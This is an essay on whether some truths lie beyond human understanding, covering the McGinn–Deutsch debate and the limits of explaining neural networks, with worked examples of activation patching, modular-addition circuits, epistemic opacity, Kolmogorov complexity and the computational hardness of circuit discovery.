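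Experiments confirm these predictions very accurately, but it is hard to see how electrons could behave this way. The physicist Richard Feynman said that "nobody understands quantum mechanics".

McGinn wrote in 1993 that it is "numbingly difficult to make sense of" how matter gives rise to consciousness, and that "the head spins in theoretical disarray". Vlerick and Boudry point out that this describes confusion, and that many physicists have felt the same about their own successful theories. Boudry and colleagues ask whether McGinn would say that humans are closed to the quantum world. If so, closure doesn't prevent people from having an extremely accurate theory. If not, bewilderment is only weak evidence of closure.

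This is a good objection to those passages, but not to McGinn's 1989 argument about introspection, perception and inference. That argument does not confuse the two kinds of access, because it concerns whether people can find the theory, not how they would feel if they had it. It is doubtful for other reasons.

In *Мистерианство на границе философии сознания и когнитивных наук*, a Russian review of recent arguments about McGinn's position, Pavlov (2024) replies that the tesseract is a poor comparison. Anyone who adds a fourth dimension to geometry gets tesseracts automatically, and physicists can check the curvature of spacetime by measurement. By contrast, philosophers have many conflicting theories of consciousness and no agreed way to tell which is true. Pavlov suggests that, for McGinn, intuitive understanding would identify the true one.

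Intuitive understanding would be an unreliable test of whether a theory is correct. Watson's scheme for making proteins and Fatio's theory of gravity were easy to grasp but wrong. But Pavlov is right that the examples from physics depend on experiments. If people could neither test a theory of consciousness nor make intuitive sense of it, they might have the correct theory and not know it.

### How people extend their minds

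Boudry and colleagues also argue that pessimists such as McGinn and Chomsky consider only what a single, unaided brain can do. People have long used tools to do more. A Geiger counter turns radiation, which people can't sense, into audible clicks. Few people can multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads, but most twelve-year-olds can do it on paper. No scientist could work out the future climate unaided, so climate scientists use mathematical models and computers.

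These tools mainly extend representational access. Metaphors can also extend imaginative understanding. In 1911 Ernest Rutherford proposed that an atom has a small, heavy nucleus, and physicists came to picture electrons going round it like planets round the Sun. This helps only people who can already picture the solar system, which was once a strange idea. Newton had made orbits easier to picture by imagining a cannon on a very high mountain. The faster the cannonball is fired, the further it travels before landing, and if it is fast enough, it falls all the way round the Earth without landing.

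The planetary picture of the atom is wrong, but students can use it for a while and then replace it with a better one. Parts of even quantum mechanics can become less strange. According to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, the more definite a particle's position is, the less definite its momentum. Boudry and colleagues point out that this follows from a property of all waves. A very short sound, such as a click, has no definite pitch, because pitch depends on the sound wave repeating over time. Someone who has noticed this already has some feeling for the principle.

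Boudry and colleagues add that experienced physicists often sense that a result is wrong before they can say why. De Regt takes this kind of skill as a sign that a theory is intelligible to a scientist. But the physicists still need the mathematics, and may never have a complete picture of what it describes.

The most important part of the argument is that people can combine these tools and keep inventing new ones. Boudry and colleagues suggest that animal minds may be like adding machines, which can only add, and human minds more like computers, which can run programs their designers never thought of. They imagine alien anthropologists who visit Earth 40,000 years ago, notice that humans evolved among slow, medium-sized objects, and conclude that humans will never understand curved spacetime. The aliens would have been wrong, even though human brains have changed little since then.

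This shows that we can't work out the limits of human knowledge from the brain's evolutionary history alone. But we can infer only so much from past successes, because we don't know which truths we have missed.

An endless number of possible combinations also doesn't guarantee that any of them will work. There are endlessly many ways to use a compass and an unmarked ruler, but Wantzel proved that none of them can divide every angle into three equal parts. A pessimist could argue that all human tools share some limit, perhaps because people have to be able to understand the results. However, nobody can say exactly which ideas people can reach with mathematics, computers, metaphors and whatever they invent next.

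### A wall or a swamp

Boudry and Vlerick (2018), in *The end of inquiry?*, suggest that science might slow down gradually, like someone getting stuck in a swamp. Each step would take more effort than the last, but no particular step would be impossible. Talk of mysteries suggests instead that science will one day reach a point it cannot pass. The physicist Max Planck expected something like the gradual slowdown, writing that every advance makes the next task harder and requires a greater division of labour.

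Particle physics fits this description. Rutherford inferred that atoms have a nucleus from two colleagues' benchtop experiments. A century later, physicists needed a 27-kilometre ring of magnets to find the Higgs boson, and a 2015 paper measuring its mass had 5,154 authors.

Progress can still stop if each discovery takes much more work than the last. Suppose that one discovery takes 1,000 years of work, shared among many researchers, and that each later discovery takes twice as much work as the one before. The twentieth discovery after it would take about a billion years of work. Many questions would then take too much work to answer, even though none would be beyond human understanding. A better method or a faster computer could move this practical limit.

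The two kinds of limit could also exist together. Science might continue forever, more and more slowly, and still never answer certain questions, as Chomsky argued against Deutsch. A gradual slowdown would therefore not rule out unanswerable questions, and it would make them hard to recognise, because progress on other questions would be slow too.

### Whether computing something means understanding it

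Deutsch thinks that people can understand anything that has an explanation. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he replied to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had speculated that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. An online discussion, *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, quotes the reply at length. Deutsch argues that there are only two possibilities:

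- People might lack speed or memory. Computers can make up for this, as pencil and paper have done for centuries.
- People might lack something that no computer can provide. Deutsch thinks this would mean that part of the world has no explanation, and he calls the idea "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural".

Deutsch's point about computers relies on a result Alan Turing published in 1936. Turing described a simple machine that, given the right program and enough time and memory, can carry out any computation that any other machine of its kind can. A person with a pencil and enough paper could follow the same steps. In an essay published by the Oxford Martin School, Deutsch adds that a program could in principle imitate whatever physical objects do, in as much detail as anyone wants.

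Rees answered this kind of argument in Edge's *What Scientific Idea Is Ready for Retirement?* (2014), writing that "being computable isn't the same as being conceptually graspable". Someone who has learned coordinate geometry can picture a circle from its equation. But nobody could picture the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly detailed shape, from the short rule that generates it, although a computer can draw it in a second.

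Simulating something is likewise different from understanding it, just as owning a second cistern is different from understanding the first. A simulation does help a researcher look for an explanation, because she can change one part, run the program again and see what happens. But she still has to work out the explanation, and Turing's result doesn't guarantee that she can.

Deutsch's argument is more convincing if people simulate a mind that already has the explanation. Suppose that aliens understand consciousness. If Deutsch is right about computation, people could in principle run a copy of an alien's brain, and the copy would understand consciousness too. But the people running it might not, just as the man in the philosopher John Searle's 1980 thought experiment answers questions in Chinese by following written rules for handling the symbols, without understanding a word. People could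 ask the simulated alien to teach them, but Rees and Deutsch disagree about whether humans could learn what it knows.

Deutsch's other point, about the supernatural, is weaker. A rat cannot understand a maze based on prime numbers, but the maze is not supernatural. Deutsch worries that if we accept that only superhumans can explain some things, we might as well have kept the myth of Persephone, the goddess whose yearly stay in the underworld explained winter for the ancient Greeks. But people who believed in Persephone accepted a particular explanation without good evidence, and we can think that some explanations are beyond us without doing that.

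One participant in the online discussion defends Deutsch by noting that he distinguishes computing from explaining. Deutsch calls people "universal explainers", which requires more than the ability to run any program. This reading is fair, but it means that Turing's result cannot show that people are universal explainers. In the passages quoted in the discussion, Deutsch says that human abilities seem to have arrived in a single jump and admits that we can explain very little about them. His claim about human understanding is therefore a conjecture, and a much bolder one than the claim that tools extend what people can know.

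He was more cautious in an interview quoted in Scientific American's *Is Science Infinite?*, where he said that "nothing worth understanding will always remain a mystery". This allows for permanent mysteries that are not worth understanding.

### Understanding that no one person has

In 1852 Francis Guthrie coloured a map of the counties of England and found that he needed only four colours to make every county different from its neighbours. He wondered whether this was true of all maps. Under the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough for any map in which each region is in one piece, if regions that meet only at a point do not count as neighbours. The theorem was proved with a computer's help, so the proof is a good test of whether people understand what they learn that way.

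Suppose some maps need five colours, and take one with the fewest countries. It cannot contain a country with three or fewer neighbours. If it did, we could merge that country into one of its neighbours and colour the smaller map with four colours. We could then put the country back and give it a colour that none of its neighbours has.

Every map has at least one country with five or fewer neighbours, so this leaves only the cases of four and five. In 1879 Alfred Kempe dealt correctly with four neighbours, but his argument for five contained a mistake that nobody noticed for 11 years. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken replaced that argument with a list of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries. They showed that any smallest map needing five colours would have to contain one of these arrangements. A computer then took more than 1,000 hours to check that no such map could contain any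 of them.

No mathematician has gone through all the cases in the proof of the four color theorem by hand. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that relying on a computer to check them had brought something like experiment into mathematics. In 2005 Georges Gonthier used a different program to verify the whole proof, which left little doubt that the theorem is true but did not give a reason for it that one person could take in.

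Mathematicians understand how the proof is organised and why it would work if every case checks out. The proof uses only concepts that people can learn, so it is not an example of cognitive closure. But it shows that a tool can extend what people know much further than what they understand.

Pavlov makes a similar objection about teams. If no member of a team can understand some truth, he asks, who would understand it when the team finds it? He argues that people cannot merge into one larger mind. Boudry and colleagues cite Dennett's answer that we think understanding must belong to individuals only because of a prejudice based on the ideal of the lone genius.

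Whether teamwork removes the limit depends on why individuals fail. Division of labour helps when a subject is too large for one person. Among the thousands of physicists who measured the mass of the Higgs boson, some understood the magnets, some the detectors and some the statistics, and others understood how these fitted together. Division of labour does not help if everyone lacks the same concept, just as a hundred dogs would understand water pressure no better than one. But a team can also develop a concept over several generations and then teach it to its members. No one person could have got from counting sheep to complex numbers, which students now learn in a few weeks. Pavlov's question assumes that the members would remain unable to understand the truth, but they might learn to understand it.

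### Whether a theory without a grasp of it is enough

Arıkan Sandıkçıoğlu (2020) defends McGinn more directly in *McGinn’in Bilişsel Kapalılık Tezinin Bir Değerlendirmesi*, a Turkish evaluation of McGinn's closure thesis. Arıkan Sandıkçıoğlu argues that what Vlerick and Boudry call representational understanding is too weak to count as access to the truth. Owning a book that explains a scientific theory doesn't give someone access to the theory in any interesting sense, and a seven-year-old who has just learned to read could read Newton's physics aloud without understanding it. Arıkan Sandıkçıoğlu cites the philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig, who holds that understanding requires grasping how the parts of a body of information fit together. On this view, if people could never grasp the true theory of consciousness, they would be closed to it even if someone wrote it down for them.

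The child does show that having an accurate description is not enough. But physicists can do more than read out quantum mechanics. They derive results from it, see which assumptions a result depends on, find mistakes, and design new experiments. So they grasp how the parts of the theory fit together, as Kvanvig requires, even if they cannot picture an electron going through two slits.

"Grasping" a theory can mean seeing how its claims support one another, or finding it intuitive. Arıkan Sandıkçıoğlu makes a good case that understanding a theory requires seeing these connections, but not that it requires finding the theory intuitive. Defending McGinn this way would require showing that people could never use the correct theory of consciousness as skilfully as physicists use quantum mechanics, and his remarks about bewilderment do not show that.

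### Who has to prove what

Boudry and colleagues conclude that anyone who says people will never solve a certain problem has the burden of proving that no combination of tools would help, including tools not yet invented. They add that McGinn would need to know a great deal about consciousness, the human mind and why the two do not match, which seems to be more than his own view allows him to know.

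McGinn's claim is about every future attempt to explain consciousness, so it needs an argument that covers them all. A pessimist might reasonably complain that nobody could meet such a high standard, but McGinn could have faced a lower one by claiming only that people may never explain consciousness.

Optimists who make equally strong claims have the same burden of proof. If Deutsch says that people can understand everything that has an explanation, he needs a reason to think that some combination of tools will work in every case. Vlerick and Boudry argue only that McGinn's argument fails, and they accept that this doesn't show that the human mind can understand everything. They can therefore agree with Demircioglu, who argues in *On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure* only that the comparison with animals shows that human cognitive closure is possible.

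## What a full explanation of a neural network would be

As with the four-colour theorem, people can have every step of a neural network's calculation checked and still not see why the network produces its result. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this the "strange paradox" of the field. They compare it to the position of a physicist who knows all the fundamental particles and forces and can move any atom at will, but still has work to do before she understands a thunderstorm.

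### Three levels of description

In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can describe a system that processes information. A shop till illustrates them:

- The computational level is what the system works out, and why. The till adds up prices, because the total is what the customer owes.
- The algorithmic level is how the system represents things and what steps it goes through. An old till adds decimal digits and carries the tens, while a modern one adds in binary.
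- The implementation level is what physically carries out the steps, such as cogs or transistors.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi put a network's arithmetic at the implementation level, along with the chips that perform it, and say that people know essentially everything about that level. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, call the same arithmetic the algorithm. Both descriptions make sense, because the arithmetic is a procedure that the chips carry out. But two networks of the same design do the same kind of arithmetic even if one translates French and the other plays chess. People don't know the algorithm for the task, which would specify what properties of the input the network represents and how it uses them to reach an answer.

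Knowledge is also incomplete at the computational level. A language model's developers know they trained it to predict the next word, but they do not know which smaller problems it solves to do this, such as working out whom "she" refers to.

### Activation patching

One way to look for the algorithm is activation patching, which means copying activations from one run of a network into another. Suppose a language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A researcher who wants to know where the network represents the city could do the following:

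1. Run the network on the Eiffel Tower sentence and save all the activations.
2. Run it on the Colosseum sentence and note the scores it gives to "Paris" and "Rome".
3. Run the Colosseum sentence again, but overwrite the activations at one place with the saved ones. Everything after that place responds as usual.
4. See how far the scores have moved towards "Paris".
5. Repeat this for other places in the network.

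If "Paris" was 4 points ahead of "Rome" in the first run and 4 points behind in the second, the difference to account for is 8 points. A patch that puts "Paris" 2 points ahead has moved the scores by 6 of those points, or 75 per cent.

Like holding down the float in a cistern, this is an intervention, because the researcher alone fixes the activations.

Patching can also help show what activations represent. Following Jacqueline Harding, Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that activations represent a property only if they carry information about it, the network uses that information, and a suitable patch can make the network get the property wrong. In the example, the patch makes the network treat the Colosseum as if it were in Paris. Carrying information is not enough, because later parts of the network may not use it.

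A successful patch shows that a component matters, but it may not show what the component does. Removing a radio's batteries stops the music, but the batteries do not determine which station plays. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, call this the difference between causal relevance and causal role. To establish a role, they recommend stating what operation the component performs and predicting which later quantities an intervention should change and which it should leave unchanged.

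The rest of the system can also hide or exaggerate a component's importance. When scientists suddenly silence one region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's song suffers, but birds with permanent damage to that region recover their song. Hu and colleagues report that parts of a network can likewise make up for a removed part. They add that patching results can depend on how researchers alter the input and measure the effect.

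### Two kinds of faithfulness

A teacher might think that a pupil works out 6 × 7 by adding six sevens, when the pupil actually remembers the answer from a table. The teacher's explanation correctly predicts the pupil's answer but gets the steps wrong. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms, it has behavioural faithfulness but not explanatory faithfulness.

An explanation of a network is behaviourally faithful if it correctly predicts the network's outputs. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that it also correctly predicts the activations in each intermediate layer over a stated range of inputs.

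A complete printout of the network's arithmetic would be perfectly faithful in both ways, but nobody would learn anything from it. A full explanation also has to be shorter than the network, which requires picking out regularities in what the network does. Being shorter is not enough, because a compressed computer file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. A full explanation would therefore have to match the network's steps closely, in terms that people can use to predict what would happen if part of the network changed.

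### A network that adds by turning

A clock adds modulo 12. Its count starts again after 12, so seven hours after nine o'clock is four o'clock. Addition modulo 113 works the same way with the numbers from 0 to 112, so 100 + 50 gives 37. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a network to add modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network was a one-layer transformer, a small version of the design used in large language models.

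They concluded that the network turns numbers into angles and adds the angles. It does this at five "frequencies", *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For each one, let *w* = 360° × *k* / 113. On their account, the network adds *a* and *b* in four steps:

1. It represents *a* by cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), which are the coordinates of a point on a circle, and does the same for *b*.
2. It combines these to get the coordinates for the sum:
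   - cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)
   - sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)
3. It gives each possible answer *c* a score:
   - cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)
4. It adds up each answer's scores at the five frequencies and picks the answer with the highest total.

Take 100 + 50 at frequency 14, where adding 1 turns the point by about 44.6°. Leaving out complete turns, 100 lies at 140.2° and 50 at 70.1°. Step 2 gives:

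- cosine: (−0.768 × 0.341) − (0.640 × 0.940) = −0.864
- sine: (0.640 × 0.341) + (−0.768 × 0.940) = −0.504

These are the coordinates of the point at 210.3°, where 37 lies. The network needs no separate step for sums above 112, because adding 113 moves the point through exactly 14 full turns, back to where it was.

The right answer always scores 1, but at a single frequency some wrong answers come very close. At frequency 14, for example, 45 lies only 3.2° from 37. The other frequencies separate them, as these scores show if each frequency counts equally:

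| Frequency | Score for 37 | Score for 38 | Score for 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1.00 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1.00 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5.00 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

The evidence for this account comes partly from interventions. When Nanda and colleagues removed any of the five frequencies from the network's scores, its error rose sharply, but removing other frequencies did not raise it. They also fitted a formula made of sines and cosines at a single frequency to each of 433 of the 512 units in the middle layer. Replacing those units' activations with the formulas' values left the network's accuracy unchanged.

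The account also let researchers detect learning that the network's answers did not show. The network learned its training pairs early, but it did badly on all other pairs until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when it quickly became almost perfect on them. By tracking the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues found that the turning mechanism had been developing gradually since about pass 1,400.

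### What later work corrected

Nanda and colleagues' account was still what Machamer, Darden and Craver call a sketch, because it contained a black box. It described the inputs and outputs of the network's middle layer, but not how the layer turned one into the other. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explained that step in similar networks that added modulo 59.

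These networks start by averaging the two points on the circle. For 100 and 50 in the example above, the average is at 105.1°, halfway between 140.2° and 70.1°. The middle layer then has to double this angle to get 210.3°. Yip and colleagues found that each unit in the layer in effect calculates the area of a thin rectangle, and that the rectangles together approximate the area under a curve. That area is ⅔ cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is the score from step 3 multiplied by a constant.

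Averaging fails when the two points are on opposite sides of the circle, because their average is the centre, which has no direction. The networks make up for this by using additional frequencies.

In 2023 Ziqian Zhong and colleagues had named this method the "pizza" and Nanda's the "clock", and reported that networks with slightly different designs learned different methods. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, compared hundreds of trained networks and found that both designs begin in nearly the same way, by adding the two points. They conclude that the clock could exist but does not arise naturally. They worked modulo 59, so they did not test Nanda's network. But if their result carries over to it, Nanda's account was right about the angles and the scores and wrong about how the network first combines the two numbers.

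*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compares what these methods have in common to the Chinese remainder theorem. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder allows several numbers, but only 10 fits both. Each of a network's frequencies also narrows down the possible numbers, but less exactly. For instance, frequency 14 hardly distinguishes 37 from 45, but frequency 35 does. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in networks of different designs with up to four layers. The number of frequencies grew only with the logarithm of the modulus, so doubling the modulus added roughly a fixed number of them.

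The mechanism can also be part of a larger one. *Assign and Add*, a 2026 study of compositional arithmetic, found a unit with almost exactly the expected pattern of activity in a network trained on a wider task.

These accounts explain how the trained networks add, but not why training produces this method. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) describes that question as not yet fully answered. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) proves that a single unit trained on the task need not settle on one frequency. An explanation of the mechanism can be complete without explaining why training produces it, just as someone can understand how a cistern works without knowing how its inventor came up with it.

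### Precision, purpose and concepts

Whether Nanda and colleagues fully explained the network's scores depends on how closely an explanation has to match them. Their formula accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the scores. When they replaced the real scores with the formula's, the error on new pairs fell to about a fifth of what it had been. The formula is therefore better at addition than the network, so it leaves out something the network does, and checking only whether the answers are right would not reveal the omission.

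Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob: "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision." They add that researchers also have to choose how to measure precision.

The right choice depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who wants to guarantee that a network will never do something dangerous needs a more precise explanation than someone who wants to nudge its behaviour. Williams and colleagues make a similar point about dividing a network into parts. They see no reason to expect a single correct division, just as biologists study molecules, cells and organs without treating any one level as the true one.

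Some explanations are still better than others. A walker and a pilot need different maps of the same valley, but either map could have the river in the wrong place. Once researchers have said what they want to explain and how precisely, experiments can show that their explanation is wrong.

An explanation also depends on the concepts people use. Earlier research suggested that networks multiply modulo a number in a more complicated way than they add, because their activity seemed to involve all the frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that this pattern came from analysing the numbers in a way that suits addition. It describes a network that multiplies modulo 113 by turning multiplication into addition.

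The trick is easier to see modulo 7, where every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. For example, 3² = 9, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7, and 3³ = 27, which leaves 6. To multiply 2 by 6, we can add the exponents 2 and 3 to get 3⁵ = 243, which leaves 5. Multiplying directly gives 12, which also leaves 5. If we describe the numbers by their exponents, the network uses only a few frequencies. Researchers could explain the network once they had found this concept, although the network itself was no simpler than before.

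### Where Hume's argument applies

Hume argued that nobody observes causal necessity in bodies or minds. Applying this to neural networks extends his argument and is not a finding of the research above. How far it applies depends on whether we are discussing the network as a mathematical function, a general claim about its behaviour, or the machine that runs it.

A network's output follows deductively from its weights and its input. For example, the edge-detecting unit must give 0.50 for inputs of 0.9 and 0.2. Anyone who can do the arithmetic can work this out without having seen the unit run, and can't suppose a different result without contradiction. Hume said that we can't deduce an effect from any observed cause in this way.

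The same is true of activation patching. Someone can work out what a given patch would do to a given input by calculation alone, although in practice a computer does the calculation, so in this respect nothing about the network is hidden. But the necessity is mathematical, like that of 7 + 5 equaling 12, where the numbers don't cause anything to happen. It is not the causal connection Hume was looking for.

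By contrast, researchers test a claim such as "this feature causes the network to refuse dangerous requests" on some inputs and infer by induction that it holds for the rest. They could avoid induction with the addition network by checking all 12,769 pairs, but they cannot check every possible request to a language model.

A pattern can hold in every case checked and fail in a later one, even when each case is mathematically necessary. In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that, up to any limit above 1, at least half of the whole numbers have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. This is true for every limit up to 906,150,256 and false for the next one. Similarly, a feature in a neural network that had the same effect on a million inputs could have a different effect on another.

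Networks still differ from billiard balls in an important way, because a general claim about what a network computes can sometimes be proved from its weights. Yip and colleagues did something like this when they calculated a limit on how far the middle layer's output could be from the curve's true area, without running the layer on every pair. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) states that explanatory theories can be shown to be false but never proved true, which seems too strong for networks. If a proof is too hard to find, researchers have to rely on induction, but Hume's argument does not show that a proof is impossible.

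Even with a proof about the network, researchers would not know which inputs it will receive. If they say that a feature rarely causes trouble in ordinary use, they are relying on what users have typed so far, and users may later type something different.

Hume's argument applies in full to the physical machine. Engineers know that a voltage at one point in a transistor lets current flow through another. They can explain this by the laws that electrons follow, but they know those laws only from experience. Nor does a proof about the function guarantee that the chip will compute it. A particle from space can flip a stored bit, and the machine may then give an answer that does not follow from the weights in the file.

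## Limits set by size and computation

Some language models have about a trillion weights, which would take a person about 32,000 years to read at one per second. Calculating one word of output by hand would take at least as long if the network used every weight.

Computers remove that practical limit, but size could still limit understanding in principle. The network's behaviour might have no description short enough for a person to use, or it might have one that would take too long to find.

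### Epistemic opacity

In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" at that time. This opacity can be temporary, as when the owner of a locked cistern has not yet found the key. A process is essentially opaque to a person if her nature makes it impossible for her to know all of those elements. Humphreys argues that most computer simulations are essentially opaque to people because they run through too many steps too quickly for any person or group to follow.

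In *Opacity thought through*, Beisbart (2021) objects that this definition does not make clear which elements are relevant. If we divide a climate simulation into large steps that each compute the state of the climate at one time, the steps seem relevant, but there may be few enough for a scientist to look at the result of each. If we divide it into single additions, nobody could know them all, but it is doubtful that every addition is relevant, just as a person can understand a cistern without knowing the path of each water molecule. The simulation may therefore not count as opaque on either division.

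Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed a revised definition in 2018, under which a process is opaque to someone who cannot survey all the steps that justify its result. Beisbart takes this to mean that nobody can check the steps by hand. Read this way, the definition avoids the problem, because a climate simulation is too long to check by hand however we divide it into steps. The computer's part in the proof of the four-colour theorem is opaque in the same way.

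Beisbart accepts that simulations are opaque in this sense but thinks opacity involves more than the number of steps. He proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its results arise. San Pedro also argues, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, that opacity comes in degrees.

Beisbart's definition suits neural networks better. The network that adds modulo 113 does as much arithmetic now as it did before Nanda and colleagues studied it, but it is less opaque because people know that it adds angles. By this definition, a network can be hard to check by hand and still be fairly easy to understand.

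### Understanding as compression

The account of the addition network is useful partly because it is much shorter than a list of 12,769 answers. Wilkenfeld (2019), in *Understanding as Compression*, holds that understanding something means having compressed information about it that one can use to generate more when needed. Someone who understands a cistern does not have to memorise the flow of water for every height of the float.

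The physicist Steven Weinberg, whom Humphreys quotes, argued that a computer following every molecule in a glass of water would produce only "a mountain of computer tape", and nobody would know how to find the water's turbulence or temperature in it. *Compressing Graphs*, a later account, adds that what a person understands has the form of a graph, a set of items with connections between them. A compressed computer file hides these connections, which may be why it gives people no understanding.

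The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of digits is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. It is a standard measure of how far the string can be compressed. A million alternating 0s and 1s have low complexity, and so do the first million digits of π, which look random but come from a short program.

Most strings cannot be produced by a program much shorter than the string itself. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits (0s and 1s), but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs that are more than 10 bits shorter. At most one string in 1,024 can therefore have a program that short.

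A neural network's weights are a highly compressed description of its behaviour. For a network with 300 on-off inputs, a complete table of outputs would have 2³⁰⁰ rows, vastly more than even a trillion weights. But a person would need a far shorter description than the weights to understand the network. If no complete description is that short, every explanation a person could use would leave out some of the network's behaviour, and they could learn the rest only by running it.

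The details an explanation leaves out may not matter. A language model that can name the birthplaces of a million people has to store something about each of them, and no explanation will make that list much shorter. But people understand a telephone directory without learning the numbers, and they could understand how the model looks up a birthplace without knowing every entry. It would be more serious if even an approximate description of when the model obeys a dangerous request had to be long.

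A short program can also fail to explain anything. A few pages of code could retrain the addition network from the same starting weights and reproduce every number in its file. The file's Kolmogorov complexity is therefore low, yet the code contains nothing about angles. Having the code would not count as understanding on Wilkenfeld's account either, unless someone could use it to work out what she wanted to know about the network.

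It is generally impossible to prove that a network has no short description. Gregory Chaitin discovered why in the early 1970s. Suppose mathematicians could prove, for some particular string, that no program shorter than a million bits prints it. We could then write a program that goes through every possible proof in order, stops at the first one that reaches a conclusion of this kind, and prints the string. This program would be far shorter than a million bits, contradicting what was proved. So no such proof can exist if the mathematicians' axioms prove only truths.

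Chaitin's result concerns descriptions of every kind. People can still prove narrower claims, for instance by testing every circuit of up to five units in a small network and finding that none performs the task. But a pessimist who says that a large network has no short description at all cannot expect to prove it the way Wantzel proved that some compass-and-ruler constructions are impossible, though an optimist could refute the claim by finding a short description.

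### Why some searches take too long

A circuit is a subset of a network's units and connections that carries out a particular behaviour. A small circuit could be the start of a short explanation, but someone has to find it. Fifty units have 2⁵⁰ subsets, or about 10¹⁵. A computer that tested a billion a second would finish in 13 days. A hundred units have about 10³⁰ subsets, and the same computer would need 40 trillion years.

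A search can be fast even when the number of possibilities is huge. There are 10¹⁹⁶ ways to connect 100 towns by cable without any loops. To find the cheapest, an engineer can keep adding the cheapest remaining link that does not close a loop, and mathematicians have proved that this always works. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square. If the time grows as the square, doubling the size multiplies the time by four, whereas if the only method is to test every subset, each added unit doubles the time.

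For many problems, nobody knows a fast way to find an answer, even though proposed answers are easy to check. For example, a crowd of 1,000 people might include 20 who all know one another. If someone points out 20 people, we need to check only 190 pairs, but finding such a group could take an extremely long time.

NP is the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. A problem is NP-hard if a tractable method for it would give a tractable method for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. The problem about the crowd is NP-complete. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has a tractable method, but nobody has proved it.

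### The complexity of finding circuits

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, proved that many of the questions researchers ask about circuits are NP-hard. They studied multilayer perceptrons, networks in which every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next. One of their proofs turns the problem about the crowd into a network with four layers:

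1. A single input unit switches on everything in the second layer.
2. The second layer has a unit for each person.
3. The third layer has a unit for each pair of people who know each other, and it is active only if the units for both people are.
4. The output unit gives 1 only if enough of the pair units are active.

To look for three people who all know one another, we make the output unit give 1 only when at least three pair units are active. The whole network then gives 1 as long as the crowd contains at least three pairs of acquaintances. Next, we ask whether a circuit of at most eight units also gives 1. It must include the input unit, the output unit and three pair units, which leaves room for only three people. Three people can form three pairs of acquaintances only if they all know one another. A fast method for finding small circuits would therefore also find such groups quickly,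 whatever their size.

Researchers ask for several kinds of circuit, depending on what they want to do with it. These are some of the results, where *k* is a limit on the number of units:

| What the researcher asks for | For given inputs | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| At most *k* units that give the network's output on their own | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| At most *k* units whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
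| At most *k* units to patch so that the network gives a chosen output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| At most *k* units that overlap with every circuit sufficient for the output | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Units that respond to one set of inputs and not to another | Tractable | Not settled |
| A sufficient circuit with at least one unit it cannot do without | Tractable | Not settled |

Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder still. They resemble asking whether a chess player has a move that works against every possible reply. Here the move is a choice of circuit, and the replies are all the inputs on which the circuit might differ from the network. Even checking a proposed circuit is hard, because there can be far too many inputs to try them all. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why circuits that match a network on test inputs often fail on others.

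The problem also arises in shallow networks. The network in the proof has only four layers, one input, one output, and no connection weight greater than 1. A small circuit size does not help in general either. A network of 1,000 units contains about 2.6 × 10²³ sets of ten units, and Adolfi and colleagues' results make it unlikely that any method avoids this kind of growth in every case. Limiting both the depth and the width of the network helps, but only because the whole network is then small.

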